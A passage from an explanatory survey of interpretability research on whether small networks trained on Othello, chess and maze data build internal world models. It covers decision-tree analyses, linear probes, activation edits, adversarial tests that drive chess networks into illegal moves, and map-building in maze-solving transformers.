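In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each MLP neuron. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, up to four in a row, that ends in a predicted activation. The questions could be about the contents of any square, the latest move, or the discs that move flipped. A neuron follows a short rule if its tree predicts its activation well.

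In the sixth layer, trees accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45 percent). The blog post *othello gpt 1* (2025) describes a neuron in the same layer that activates strongly when F2 is empty, F3 is "yours" and F4 is "mine", and raises the score for F2. A disc on F2 would enclose the one on F3, so the move is legal.

Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, across whole layers at a time, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they deleted the same neurons or fixed them at their average values, accuracy fell sharply, with the largest drops for the sixth and seventh layers. This comparison somewhat favors the trees, because they received the true board as input, while the network has to compute it.

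In a finer test, the researchers targeted individual rules. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one along a row or column. They deleted the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other was. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block.

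| Move's probability after deletion | Targeted pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of positions | 7.9% of positions |
| Below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of positions | 0.8% of positions |

The neurons help predict the moves that their trees describe. But in about two-thirds of the targeted positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues also cite Jim Maar's work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones. Singh and colleagues' short rules do not capture this process.

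### Sparse features on a smaller board

A neuron may have no short rule because it responds to several unrelated things. In a UCLA master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) tried to separate these responses. The network was smaller than Othello-GPT, with six layers, and played on a 6 × 6 board. Zhang trained sparse autoencoders on its residual stream and transcoders to replace its MLPs. A transcoder computes an MLP's output from a few active features out of 8,192. The substitutes lowered the network's legal-move accuracy, originally 99.6 percent, by at most a third of a percentage point.

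Zhang then fitted decision trees to the features. Each tree checked up to ten yes-or-no facts about the game in a row, chosen from about 700. The table shows the share of features that the trees predicted almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99) or fairly well (above 0.90).

| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | Autoencoder, above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% |
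| 2 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% |

Near-perfect rules are common in the first layer, where many features record simple facts, such as whether anyone has played on a certain square, but rare in the last layer. At the looser threshold, however, the share for transcoders starts to rise again after the fourth layer. The late features may therefore still follow rules, though long ones. Zhang cautions that most of the last layer's rules at this threshold come from deep trees that people can't readily understand.

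Zhang also edited features in six experiments, all on a single game. In one, Zhang swapped the activation of the feature for the latest move, to square 32, with that of the feature for square 18. The probability of a move that would be legal only after a move to square 18 rose from 0.05 to 14.1 percent. In another, Zhang turned off nine features that indicated an opposing disc on one square. The probability of a move that was illegal because of that disc rose from 0.02 to 7.4 percent, but the probability of moves that were legal only because of it fell only from 25.7 to 21.8 percent, so the edit was far from complete.

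A third edit, turning off one second-layer feature, raised the total probability the network gave to legal moves from 75 to 91 percent. One would expect this from a rule that misfires in some positions, as neuron 421 does in Othello-GPT.

### Shortcuts in simpler problems

Simpler problems show more clearly how a few layers can replace many steps. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied systems with a fixed set of states, in which the current state and the next input determine the next state. They call a solution a shortcut if it needs far fewer layers than there are inputs, and such a solution can be perfectly accurate.

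One general shortcut combines inputs in pairs. The first layer computes the combined effect of every two neighboring inputs, the second combines pairs into groups of four, and so on, so that six layers cover 64 inputs. Liu and colleagues proved that this works for any such system if the network is wide enough, but the width in their proof grows with the number of states. There are about 7 × 10²⁹ ways to fill an Othello board, counting impossible ones, and Othello-GPT's residual stream has only 512 numbers. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a network of this size can compute the board exactly.

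Some systems have even shorter solutions. A network can tell whether a light is on by counting the switch presses and checking whether the count is odd, which takes one layer. In experiments on 19 systems with sequences of 100 inputs, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99 percent accuracy on every system. However, the solutions were brittle. On the switch problem, accuracy dropped when presses were much more or less frequent than in training, and when sequences were longer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks computed a count and failed on counts that were rare in training. Recurrent networks, which update a state at every step, did not have this problem.

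Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 shuffles. They altered the first shuffle, restored the original activations at different layers and positions, and measured which restorations brought back the original answer. They found no evidence that the models replayed the shuffles one by one. Some models combined groups of shuffles, much as in the pairwise method. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then found the right order among the rest by grouping shuffles in a similar way.

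Two training runs that differed only in the order of the training data could produce models that used different methods. Models that used the odd-or-even rule generally did worse on longer sequences, and models trained on that rule first were more likely to keep using it. These models combined a simple rule with a more structured computation, as Othello-GPT may do late in the game.

Othello is harder in two ways. A shuffle rearranges positions the same way whatever objects are in them, so two shuffles can be combined into one, but the effect of an Othello move depends on the discs already on the board. The shuffle models were also trained to predict the correct order after every step, while Othello-GPT was trained only on moves.

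### Do local rules rule out a world model?

Mitchell thinks a world model should be abstract and easy to use for answering new questions, as well as readable by a probe. She accepts that Othello-GPT's representation of the board affects its predictions, and writes that she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove the linear probe results. But if the bag-of-heuristics account is right, she thinks the network is more like Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions using circles upon circles, than like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. The network would be accurate on familiar games but could not adapt to a 10 × 10 board.

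Her objection is about how the network computes the board and doesn't settle whether the network represents one. Neuron 421 writes to the same directions that the probes read, so its rule is one step in computing the board. The sixth-layer rules instead take the board as input. A network can apply "F2 empty, F3 yours, F4 mine" only if it has information about who holds those squares. Finding more neurons that apply such rules supports the view that the network uses the board it computes.

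Such rules also work in new games, so they differ from the table of stored replies in Blockhead, an imaginary system devised by the philosopher Ned Block. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* compares the most dismissive view of language models to Blockhead.

Local rules also suit the game because a list of them can describe the legal moves exactly. A move is legal if it completes at least one straight-line pattern, and there are 960 such patterns for the 60 playable squares, or 16 per square on average. A transformer needs something like a separate copy of the rule for each square, because it reuses its weights for every move in the sequence but has no similar way to reuse them for every square on the board. A programmer would instead write one procedure and run it for every square and direction.

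Flips are more difficult, because calculating each move's flips exactly would require the finished board from the previous move, which comes too late in the network's computation. Rules that are usually right, with later layers to correct their errors, may be close to the best that a network of this shape can do, though nobody has proved this. A compact method may also exist that training did not find, or Othello-GPT may have one that researchers have not yet identified. Zhang cites Yuan and Søgaard as evidence for local heuristics rather than a unified world model, but Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models learn the layout of the board.

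Mitchell's worry about unfamiliar situations is harder to answer. Othello-GPT responds correctly to edited boards that no real game can reach, but the edits test only how it finds legal moves once it has a board. They bypass the earlier step of working out the board from past moves, where rules like neuron 421's can go wrong. The network trained without games that open with C5 did well on those games, but they share many local patterns with other games. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that games with unusual statistics, such as far more flips than random play produces, would be a harder test. The 10 × 10 board is less informative because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares, so it could not receive those moves whatever algorithm it used.

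Mitchell suggests that people form compact models because their memory and energy are limited, and that machines may need similar constraints. Othello-GPT has 25.3 million weights, according to Cao and colleagues, which leaves room for a great many rules. Zhang's network has a residual stream a quarter as wide as Othello-GPT's and still contains many exact local rules, but it is a weak test of Mitchell's idea because it also has a smaller board to represent.

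## What do networks trained on chess games represent, and do they use it?

Networks trained on chess games represent the position of every piece and estimate the players' skill. Editing either representation changes the moves a network predicts. Researchers disagree about how much the predictions depend on the represented board, because an opponent that plays only legal moves can get most of these networks to make illegal ones.

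A chess board is harder to represent than an Othello board. Each square can be empty or hold one of 12 pieces (six kinds in two colors), pieces can leave a square and return to it, and each kind moves by its own rules. The largest chess databases also consist of games between people trying to win. In Othello, linear probes had worked well only on networks trained on random games, so it was unclear whether a network trained on human games would represent the board in a way that linear probes could read as well.

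### Prompting with a square

Toshniwal and colleagues tested board tracking by giving a network a move's starting square and having it predict the ending square. For example, after the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, the prompt f1 has five legal answers: e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6.

They trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games, then tested them on 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into new games. Some prompts named the piece the player actually moved next, and others named a different piece that could have moved. The table shows how often the network's top answer was a legal square and how often it was the square the player chose.

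| Training games | Legal, piece that moved | Legal, another piece | Player's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 26.7% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 42.2% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 52.0% |

Picking a legal square at random would match the player's choice 19.6 percent of the time. The networks did worse on the other pieces, probably because players seldom have a good reason to move them, which makes such prompts unlike the training games.

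A second test measured whether the network could locate a piece, rather than predict where it could move. During training, the researchers inserted letters for the kind of piece before some of the moves, such as N for a knight. They then gave the network an ordinary game record followed by N and treated the next token it produced as the location of a knight. After training on 200,000 games, the network always named the square of a suitable piece when the letter matched the piece that moved next, and did so 99.6 percent of the time when the letter was for another kind of piece. Because the letters gave this network some information about the board during training, the result does not show what a network learns from moves alone.

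These networks are given only the moves, not the board, so they need the game's history to determine where the pieces are. When Toshniwal and colleagues restricted attention to the latest 50 tokens, or about 25 moves, the share of legal answers fell from 92.9 to 86.0 percent for networks trained on 50,000 games. With 200,000 training games, it fell only from 97.7 to 95.8 percent.

### Reading the board from a chess network

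In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers on 16 million human games from Lichess, an online chess site, and looked for a representation of the board inside them. One has 8 layers and 25 million weights, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million.

Each token is a single character in a record such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The networks therefore had to learn how characters combine into moves as well as how the pieces move. This notation usually leaves out the starting square, so they also had to work out which knight can reach f3.

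The larger network made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time, and the smaller one 99.6 percent. Against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, the larger network scored 64 percent and the smaller one 46 percent, counting a draw as half a win. Memorized games can't explain this, because Karvonen checked 100 games and found that by the tenth turn each had reached a sequence of moves that was not in the training data.

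He then trained linear probes to classify every square as empty or holding one of the 12 kinds of piece. As in the later Othello work, the labels were relative to the player about to move. The table shows results from the layer of each network where the probes were most accurate, along with results for a probe of player skill.

| Network | Contents of squares | Player skill |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
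| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Probes predict the board fairly well even from untrained networks, partly because empty squares are common and easier to predict. The difference between trained and untrained networks is larger for individual kinds of piece. For the opponent's bishops, the probe's F1 score was 0.996 on the trained 16-layer network and 0.48 on the untrained one.

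The probes were most accurate at the sixth layer of the smaller network, but did not reach similar accuracy in the larger, deeper network until the twelfth layer. The larger network computed the board over twice as many layers and represented it slightly more accurately. Karvonen had thought that a network might instead compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

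### Deleting a piece

To test whether the networks use this board, Karvonen removed pieces from it. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2. He subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations at several layers, without changing the game record. He then sampled five moves from the edited network and checked whether they were legal on a board without that pawn.

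| Network | Legal without the piece | Legal on the real board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 40.5% | 99.9% |
| 16 layers, edited | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 41.0% | 99.8% |
| 8 layers, edited | 90.4% | 81.8% |

Without an edit, most of the network's moves were illegal on the altered board, typically because it moved the piece that was supposed to be gone. The edit could have raised the score just by discouraging moves from that square, without changing a representation of the board.

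The last column is evidence against this. The edited 16-layer network's moves were legal 6.6 percentage points more often on the altered board than on the real one. So at least 6.6 percent of its moves were legal only because the piece was gone, such as a queen moving onto the vacated square. Without the edit, at most 0.1 percent of moves could have been of this kind, because 99.9 percent were legal on the real board. The edited network therefore treated the square as empty when it moved other pieces.

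The edit also had side effects. In one example, deleting the pawn on c2 made the probe's readings of the other pawns less distinct. Such damage may explain some of the 8 percent of moves that were still illegal. The strength of the edit also matters. When Karvonen searched for a suitable strength separately in each position, he found one that produced legal moves about 98 percent of the time. This figure is an upper limit because he chose the strength by checking whether the moves were legal.

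### Estimating the players' skill

Lichess gives each player an Elo rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses. Karvonen's networks never received the ratings, but he first trained a probe to predict white's rating from the networks' activations between turns 25 and 35. The probe's average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network.

The difference was modest, and guessing near the middle is fairly accurate because most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900. Karvonen therefore trained a second probe to tell players below 1550 from players above 2050. This probe was right 90.5 percent of the time on the 16-layer network, compared with 69.3 percent on an untrained one.

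An estimate of skill helps a network predict moves because strong and weak players choose differently in the same position. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied this difference with Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human moves from the board and the players' ratings. The study collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at low ratings and the best move at high ratings. A network with no information about skill would have to split its probability between the two moves. The earlier moves of a game provide evidence of skill, since a player who has already made several mistakes is more likely to make another.

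The researchers selected these positions because the prediction changes with the rating, so the positions show that skill can determine a prediction but not how often it does.

They also tested whether a low rating reduces what Maia-2 represents about the position. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96 percent accurate at every rating. They then retrained only the final output layer to choose the best move. On new positions from the collection, accuracy in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. Most of the information needed for the better move was therefore available even when Maia-2 predicted the mistake.

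Maia-2 receives the board and the ratings as input, while Karvonen's networks had to infer both. Still, the result fits Karvonen's account. His skill probes were most accurate at the last layer, while his board probes peaked earlier. He suggests that the networks work out the board and a range of possible moves in parallel with the players' skill, and that the skill estimate then influences which of those moves they choose in the final layers.

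Karvonen tested the skill representation by changing it. He averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. He then added the difference to the network's activations, or subtracted it, during 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest level. Some games began normally and others began after 20 random moves. He limited Stockfish's calculations differently than in the earlier games, so the unedited network's scores differ from its earlier ones.

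| Network and start | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Subtracting the vector made both networks much weaker. General damage could also weaken them, although more than 98 percent of their moves were still legal. The improvement from adding the vector is stronger evidence, because damage would not make a network win more games.

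The improvement was largest after random moves, which resemble very weak play. Karvonen's probe classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 such games as low skill. He suggests that the network then predicts the moves a weak player would make, and that adding the vector restores much of the ability the network already had. In normal games there was less to restore. The average rating in the training data was 1690, which Karvonen puts above the network's own level.

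### Steering a network into illegal moves

Legal-move rates are averages over ordinary games, and a network can score above 99 percent while failing in positions that such games rarely reach. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, András Balogh and Márk Jelasity searched for those positions. They call a network sound if its top choice is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample proves it unsound.

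The search is a game in which the network plays black. For each legal white move, the search measures how much probability the network would give to illegal replies, then plays the move that makes an illegal reply most likely. The search succeeds if the network makes an illegal move.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers, each with 12 layers and 86 million weights, using six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contain random legal games. The other three contain high-quality games from the database that Toshniwal and colleagues used, games Stockfish played against other programs, and human games from Lichess. The table covers the six networks trained the usual way, to predict the next token. The targeted opponent in the last column adds up the probabilities of all the illegal replies it considers.

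| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Random opponent succeeds | Targeted opponent succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100.0% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100.0% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

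None of the 24 networks was sound. The network trained on 10 million random games and the one trained on Lichess games had almost the same legal-move rate, but the targeted opponent defeated one almost every time and the other about half the time.

Some of these defeats happened because the network output the end-of-game token too early, which counts as breaking the rules, rather than because it made an illegal move. A version of the opponent that looks only at the most likely illegal reply caused a false ending in 50 percent of its games against the network trained on 10 million random games, and an illegal move in 45 percent.

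The Lichess network's better record seems to depend on positions resembling those in its training data. When Balogh and Jelasity started games with random legal moves instead of openings from that data, this version's success rate against the Lichess network rose from about 39 percent to 67 percent after 20 random moves and 86 percent after 60. They suggest that a network trained on good play gives most of its probability to a few strong moves, which tend to lead back to the kinds of positions it was trained on. The Lichess network also had fewer chances to make a mistake because its games were shorter. Against the random opponent, they lasted about 50 moves after the opening, compared with 107 for the network trained on 10 million random games, probably because the Lichess network beats weak opponents quickly.

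Many networks also failed abruptly once a game passed 150 moves (counting each player's moves separately), the length of the longest games in the training data. The problem was worst in networks trained on large datasets to give equal probability to every legal continuation, instead of predicting only the one played. These networks often lasted longer against their opponents, but the targeted opponent still succeeded in 95 percent of games against the one trained on Lichess.

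Balogh and Jelasity take the abrupt failures as a sign that the networks do not use an abstract board independent of the game's length. How the networks encode positions in the sequence may explain part of the effect. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, and the later vectors had no training data. The researchers repeated the tests with 24 networks based on LLaMA, which encodes positions by a fixed rule. Some still predicted legal moves after move 150, though they showed a strong bias toward the training length and were easier to defeat overall.

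### Do the predictions follow the probed board?

Balogh and Jelasity then trained a linear probe on the last layer of each network. The probes classified 84 to 97 percent of squares correctly on the networks trained only to predict the next token. They also trained networks jointly with their probes, so that each network learned to make the board readable as well as to predict moves. With the larger sets of games, these probes were almost perfect.

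If a network chose its moves from the board that the probe reads, positions that the probe misreads should also lead to illegal moves. The researchers tested this with an opponent that plays whichever legal move makes the probe least accurate. This opponent lowered the probe's accuracy but was poor at causing illegal moves. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded 54 percent of the time, less often than an opponent playing at random.

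They also compared the direction in which the last layer's activations would have to change to improve the predicted move with the direction that would improve the probe's prediction of the board. These two gradients were almost at right angles in every network, with average cosine distances from 0.966 to 1.000, where 1 is exactly a right angle. Unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space would give about the same result. A small change that corrects the board at this layer would therefore have almost no effect on the move.

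The most direct evidence comes from the illegal moves that the networks predicted against the opponent that targets the probe. Balogh and Jelasity checked whether each move would have been legal on the board that the probe read. For the Lichess network, only 19 percent would have been. (The paper's text describes this figure as the share that was illegal on the probed board, but only the reading in the table's caption fits its argument.) In the other 81 percent of cases, the activations contained a board accurate enough to rule out the move, but the network predicted it anyway.

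The share was even lower, at 2 percent, for the Lichess network trained together with its probe. That training gave the network a nearly perfect representation of the board at the last layer but made it only slightly harder to defeat, lowering the targeted opponent's success rate from 48 to 42 percent.

### The middle layers and the last layer

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed boards have no causal role in most of their networks, which seems to contradict Karvonen's results. One difference is that Karvonen edited from the middle layers onward, while Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer. Karvonen also tried editing one layer at a time in his eight-layer network. The table shows how often the resulting moves were legal on the altered board. Without an edit, 41.0 percent were legal on that board.

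| Layer edited | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

In Karvonen's network, editing the board representation at the fifth layer worked almost as well as editing it at several layers, while editing it at the last layer made almost no difference. By this measure, the last-layer representation has little causal role. The network has probably already used the board by that point, which would also explain why edits to the last two layers of Othello-GPT had no effect.

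This is unsurprising given how a transformer is designed. After the last layer, the network only takes weighted sums of the activations to score each token, but whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares. For example, a rook can move along a column only if every square on the way is empty, and a weighted sum of the separate squares' contents can't compute this. The network has to combine that information in earlier layers, and a board that is still readable at the end may be left over from that step.

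Balogh and Jelasity's networks may therefore use a board representation in their middle layers, and the gradient test may have been applied too late in the network to detect it. This is an inference from the two papers, and neither tests it. The networks also differ in size, notation and training, so a pattern found in Karvonen's network may not hold in Balogh and Jelasity's. Deleting chess pieces from the board representation in the middle layers of their networks would test directly whether they use it.

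The choice of layer can't explain the illegal moves, since where a researcher places a probe doesn't affect white's success. It also doesn't fully explain why training the network together with its probe helped so little. That training adjusts the earlier layers too, so one might expect it to improve any board representation they use.

A network could also represent the board correctly but misapply the rules. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the illegal moves by type and note that only two types, moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly point to a wrong board. Other types were consistently among the most common, including trying to move a piece that is blocked or must stay in place to protect the king, jumping over pieces, and placing the king next to the opposing king. The networks trained on random games had the most trouble with king moves, which require knowing every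 square the opponent attacks.

Karvonen also measured the average effect of an edit over positions not chosen to cause mistakes, while Balogh and Jelasity looked for the worst cases. A network can pass the first test and fail the second if it usually chooses moves using its representation of the board but sometimes relies on shortcuts or misapplies a rule. In the terms of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, Karvonen's networks have a *causal* world model, but the adversarial results make it unlikely that such models are *causally complete*, at least in unfamiliar positions.

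### Tracking the board in unfamiliar games

A simpler explanation for the illegal moves could be that transformers of this size can't keep track of the pieces in unusual games. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, measured this ability with a benchmark built from 10 million Lichess games. They trained networks to output the full position after every move, so a board inside such a network would not be *emergent*, but the benchmark still measures how accurately the network can track it.

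The position consists of 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for whose turn it is, which special moves are available and two counts of moves. An answer counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right. Walker and Lyons tested the networks on 10,000 human games, which last 69 moves on average, and on 10,000 random legal games, which last 328. For a third test, they cut the random games to the same lengths as the human ones.

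They compared a transformer with three recurrent designs, which update a stored state after each move. The table shows the largest version of each, which has six layers and 35 to 43 million weights.

| Network | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% |
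| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% |

The transformer was right 99.95 percent of the time on positions that never occurred in its training data, so memorized positions do not explain the scores on human games.

Among smaller networks, the recurrent ones were clearly more accurate than the transformer. With two layers and about 8 million weights, the transformer got 74 percent of positions in human games exactly right, while the recurrent networks got between 97 and 99 percent. This fits the limit described for Othello-GPT, since a transformer with few layers can't update the board one move at a time.

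The large transformer scored 97 percent on shortened random games, which suggests that lack of capacity is not the main reason for illegal moves in games of ordinary length. Balogh and Jelasity's networks had twice as many layers as that transformer and more than twice as many weights. However, half of their networks never received the board during training, and random games are an easier test than games against an opponent that searches for mistakes.

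Very long games remained difficult even for a network trained to output the board. In the full-length random games, Walker and Lyons' transformer got almost every position right in the first 20 moves and 73 percent between moves 240 and 260. By move 500 it got none exactly right, although 93 percent of the individual labels were still correct. The move counts probably contribute to these errors, because human games rarely last long enough for a network to learn such high counts. The transformer also made mistakes with the pieces, placing all of them correctly in only 81 percent of the positions in these games.

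## What do networks trained to solve mazes represent of the maze and the goal?

Small transformers trained to write out routes through mazes can build an internal map of each maze, and adding a connection to that map can change the route. Unlike an Othello or chess network, a maze network receives the full layout in its input, but as a shuffled list of connections that it has to assemble into a map. Every sequence describes a different maze, so the network has to build a new map each time.

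Mazes also let researchers study how a network represents its goal. The most detailed evidence comes from a different kind of network, which learned by trial and error to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese.

### A maze written as tokens

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) writes each maze as a sequence with four parts. Here is a made-up example with two rows and three columns, where (1,0) means row 1, column 0, counting from zero.

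| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Connections | (0,1)–(0,2); (1,0)–(1,1); (0,2)–(1,2); (0,0)–(0,1); (1,1)–(0,1) |
| Start | (1,0) |
| Target | (1,2) |
| Path | (1,0) (1,1) (0,1) (0,2) (1,2) |

Each cell is one token, and other tokens link the pairs and mark where each part begins and ends. As in Othello-GPT, the tokens do not show which cells are neighbors.

The start and the target are two cells apart in the bottom row, but the list has no connection between (1,1) and (1,2). A wall therefore blocks the direct way, and the route has to go through the top row. At (0,1), the route must avoid the dead end at (0,0). To find the route, the network has to combine four connections that appear in random order. In tests, the network receives everything except the path, which it produces one cell at a time.

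The researchers focused on two networks. The smaller one has 1.2 million weights and learned from mazes without forks, where the only choice is which way to leave the start. The larger one has 9.6 million weights and learned from mazes with forks. Its training scored only its predictions of the path, not of the connections. The table shows how both networks did on new 6 × 6 mazes.

| Network | Test mazes | Ends at the target | Crosses no wall | Exactly the shortest path |
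|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | No forks | 87.1% | 54.3% | 38.3% |
| Smaller | Forks | 94.5% | 37.5% | 24.2% |
| Larger | No forks | 64.5% | 53.5% | 38.7% |
| Larger | Forks | 99.2% | 84.0% | 82.4% |

In mazes with forks, at least 15 percent of the larger network's paths and at least 57 percent of the smaller network's ended at the target after crossing a wall. Every path in the training data ends at the target, so a network can learn to write the target last without finding a way to it. Reaching the target is therefore weak evidence that a network represents the maze's layout.

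### Reading the maze from one token

Ivanitskiy and colleagues looked for a representation of the maze by training linear probes on the activations at a single token, the one that marks the start of the path. This token comes after the whole description of the maze, so information from every connection can reach it. They trained four probes for each cell, one per side, to predict whether that side had a wall.

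On the larger network, the probes were more than 90 percent accurate by the second of its 12 layers. Some walls are easy to guess because the outer ones are always present. In a 6 × 6 maze without loops, marking every outer side as a wall and every inner side as open would be right 65 percent of the time. Some of the other transformers that the researchers trained on mazes solved them poorly, and these provide a stricter baseline. Probes on them never exceeded 80 percent accuracy.

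The probes on the larger network also improved most during the periods of training when its solutions improved most. This suggests that the map helps, but the evidence is only correlational. The smaller network never formed a map that linear probes could read clearly. Some other networks solved mazes well without such a map, although the best had one.

Whether such a map is *learned*, in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense, depends on which functions of the input count as simple. Counting how often each cell appears in the list isn't enough to recover the maze. In the example, (1,1) appears twice and has three neighbors, so the count doesn't show which neighbor is behind a wall. But a function that looks up pairs of cells could read every wall from the list. The network contributes by gathering the pairs into one vector. The map is more clearly *emergent*, because a path reveals little about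 the walls elsewhere in the maze.

### From pairs of cells to a map

Part of the grid's layout is already in the weights before the network reads a maze. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that cells a short distance apart on the grid had similar embeddings (the learned vectors that tokens start with). Every connection in the training data joins two neighbors, so the network could learn the grid's layout from the pairs of cells that appear together. The embeddings are the same for every maze, so they can't represent the walls of a particular one.

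Attention can supply that information. The researchers measured how much each attention head in the smaller network raised the score of the correct next cell, then examined the heads that contributed most. One late head, which they call an adjacency head, attends mainly to cells one open step from the current position. It also attends somewhat to neighboring cells behind a wall, which might help explain why this network's paths cross walls so often.

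In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) traced how two stronger networks build the map. The networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, each have six layers and about 19 million weights. Stan, which learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, solved 96.6 percent of mazes. Terry, which encodes positions by a fixed rule, solved 94.3 percent.

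A semicolon follows every connection in these sequences. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from each semicolon to the tokens one and three places back, which are the two cells of the connection that just ended.

Stan's three heads divide the maze like a checkerboard. One mainly copies cells of one color, and two mainly copy cells of the other color. Neighboring cells always have opposite colors, so together the heads cover both ends of every connection.

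The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after the first layer. Replacing the activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions left the networks' behavior unchanged, so the features had captured the information the networks used. The researchers then used decision trees to find which features at a semicolon indicated a particular connection. In Terry, one feature was almost enough to identify each connection, while Stan required two, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections.

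The attention heads and the autoencoder features are parts of the same mechanism. Replacing a head's output at a semicolon with its average from mazes that lacked the connection changed the feature for that connection. In Stan, the affected features followed the same checkerboard pattern as the heads.

### Adding and removing connections

Spies and colleagues then edited the map. To add a connection, they raised its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had observed in a small set of mazes. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. They ran 200 examples for each connection and checked whether the network behaved as if it were in the altered maze, counting only examples it had solved before the edit.

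Adding connections worked better than removing them in both networks. For Stan, adding worked in 35 percent of cases and removing never worked.

Stan's failures come from inputs longer than any in training. The training mazes have no loops, so removing a connection from the route would leave no way to the target. A useful removal test therefore needs a maze with an extra connection, which lengthens the input. Stan has no trained vectors for the extra positions and can't solve such mazes even before the edit.

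Adding a connection to the network's activations avoids this problem because the input stays the same length. Stan could sometimes use a connection added this way even though it would have failed if the same connection had been in the input list.

This explanation does not cover Terry, whose position encoding handles longer inputs better. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks respond more to signs that a connection is present than to its absence. Another possible reason is that the connection's two cells are still in the input after the edit, so later layers could recover the connection from those tokens, as later layers in Othello-GPT can read information that an edit has missed. No token marks a connection as absent, so nothing in the input directly contradicts an added one.

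Stan's shared feature may also explain why earlier edits based on linear probes failed. A probe finds a single direction for each connection, and moving the activations along that direction would change both the shared feature and the specific one.

The successful edits show that the map causally affects the network's path. Edits to Stan succeeded less often than edits to the Othello and chess networks, but the tests differed, since a maze edit had to change a whole path and a board-game edit only had to change the next move.

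### A network trained to find cheese

A network needs more than a map to decide where to go. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) makes this distinction for a network trained on taxi routes, where making legal turns and heading for a destination require different internal resources. The maze transformers receive their target as a token, but a network trained by reinforcement learning receives only rewards, so the goal it ends up pursuing is less certain.

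*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained to solve mazes. The network takes an image of a maze with a mouse and a piece of cheese, and outputs a probability for each possible move. It does not predict sequences. It has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

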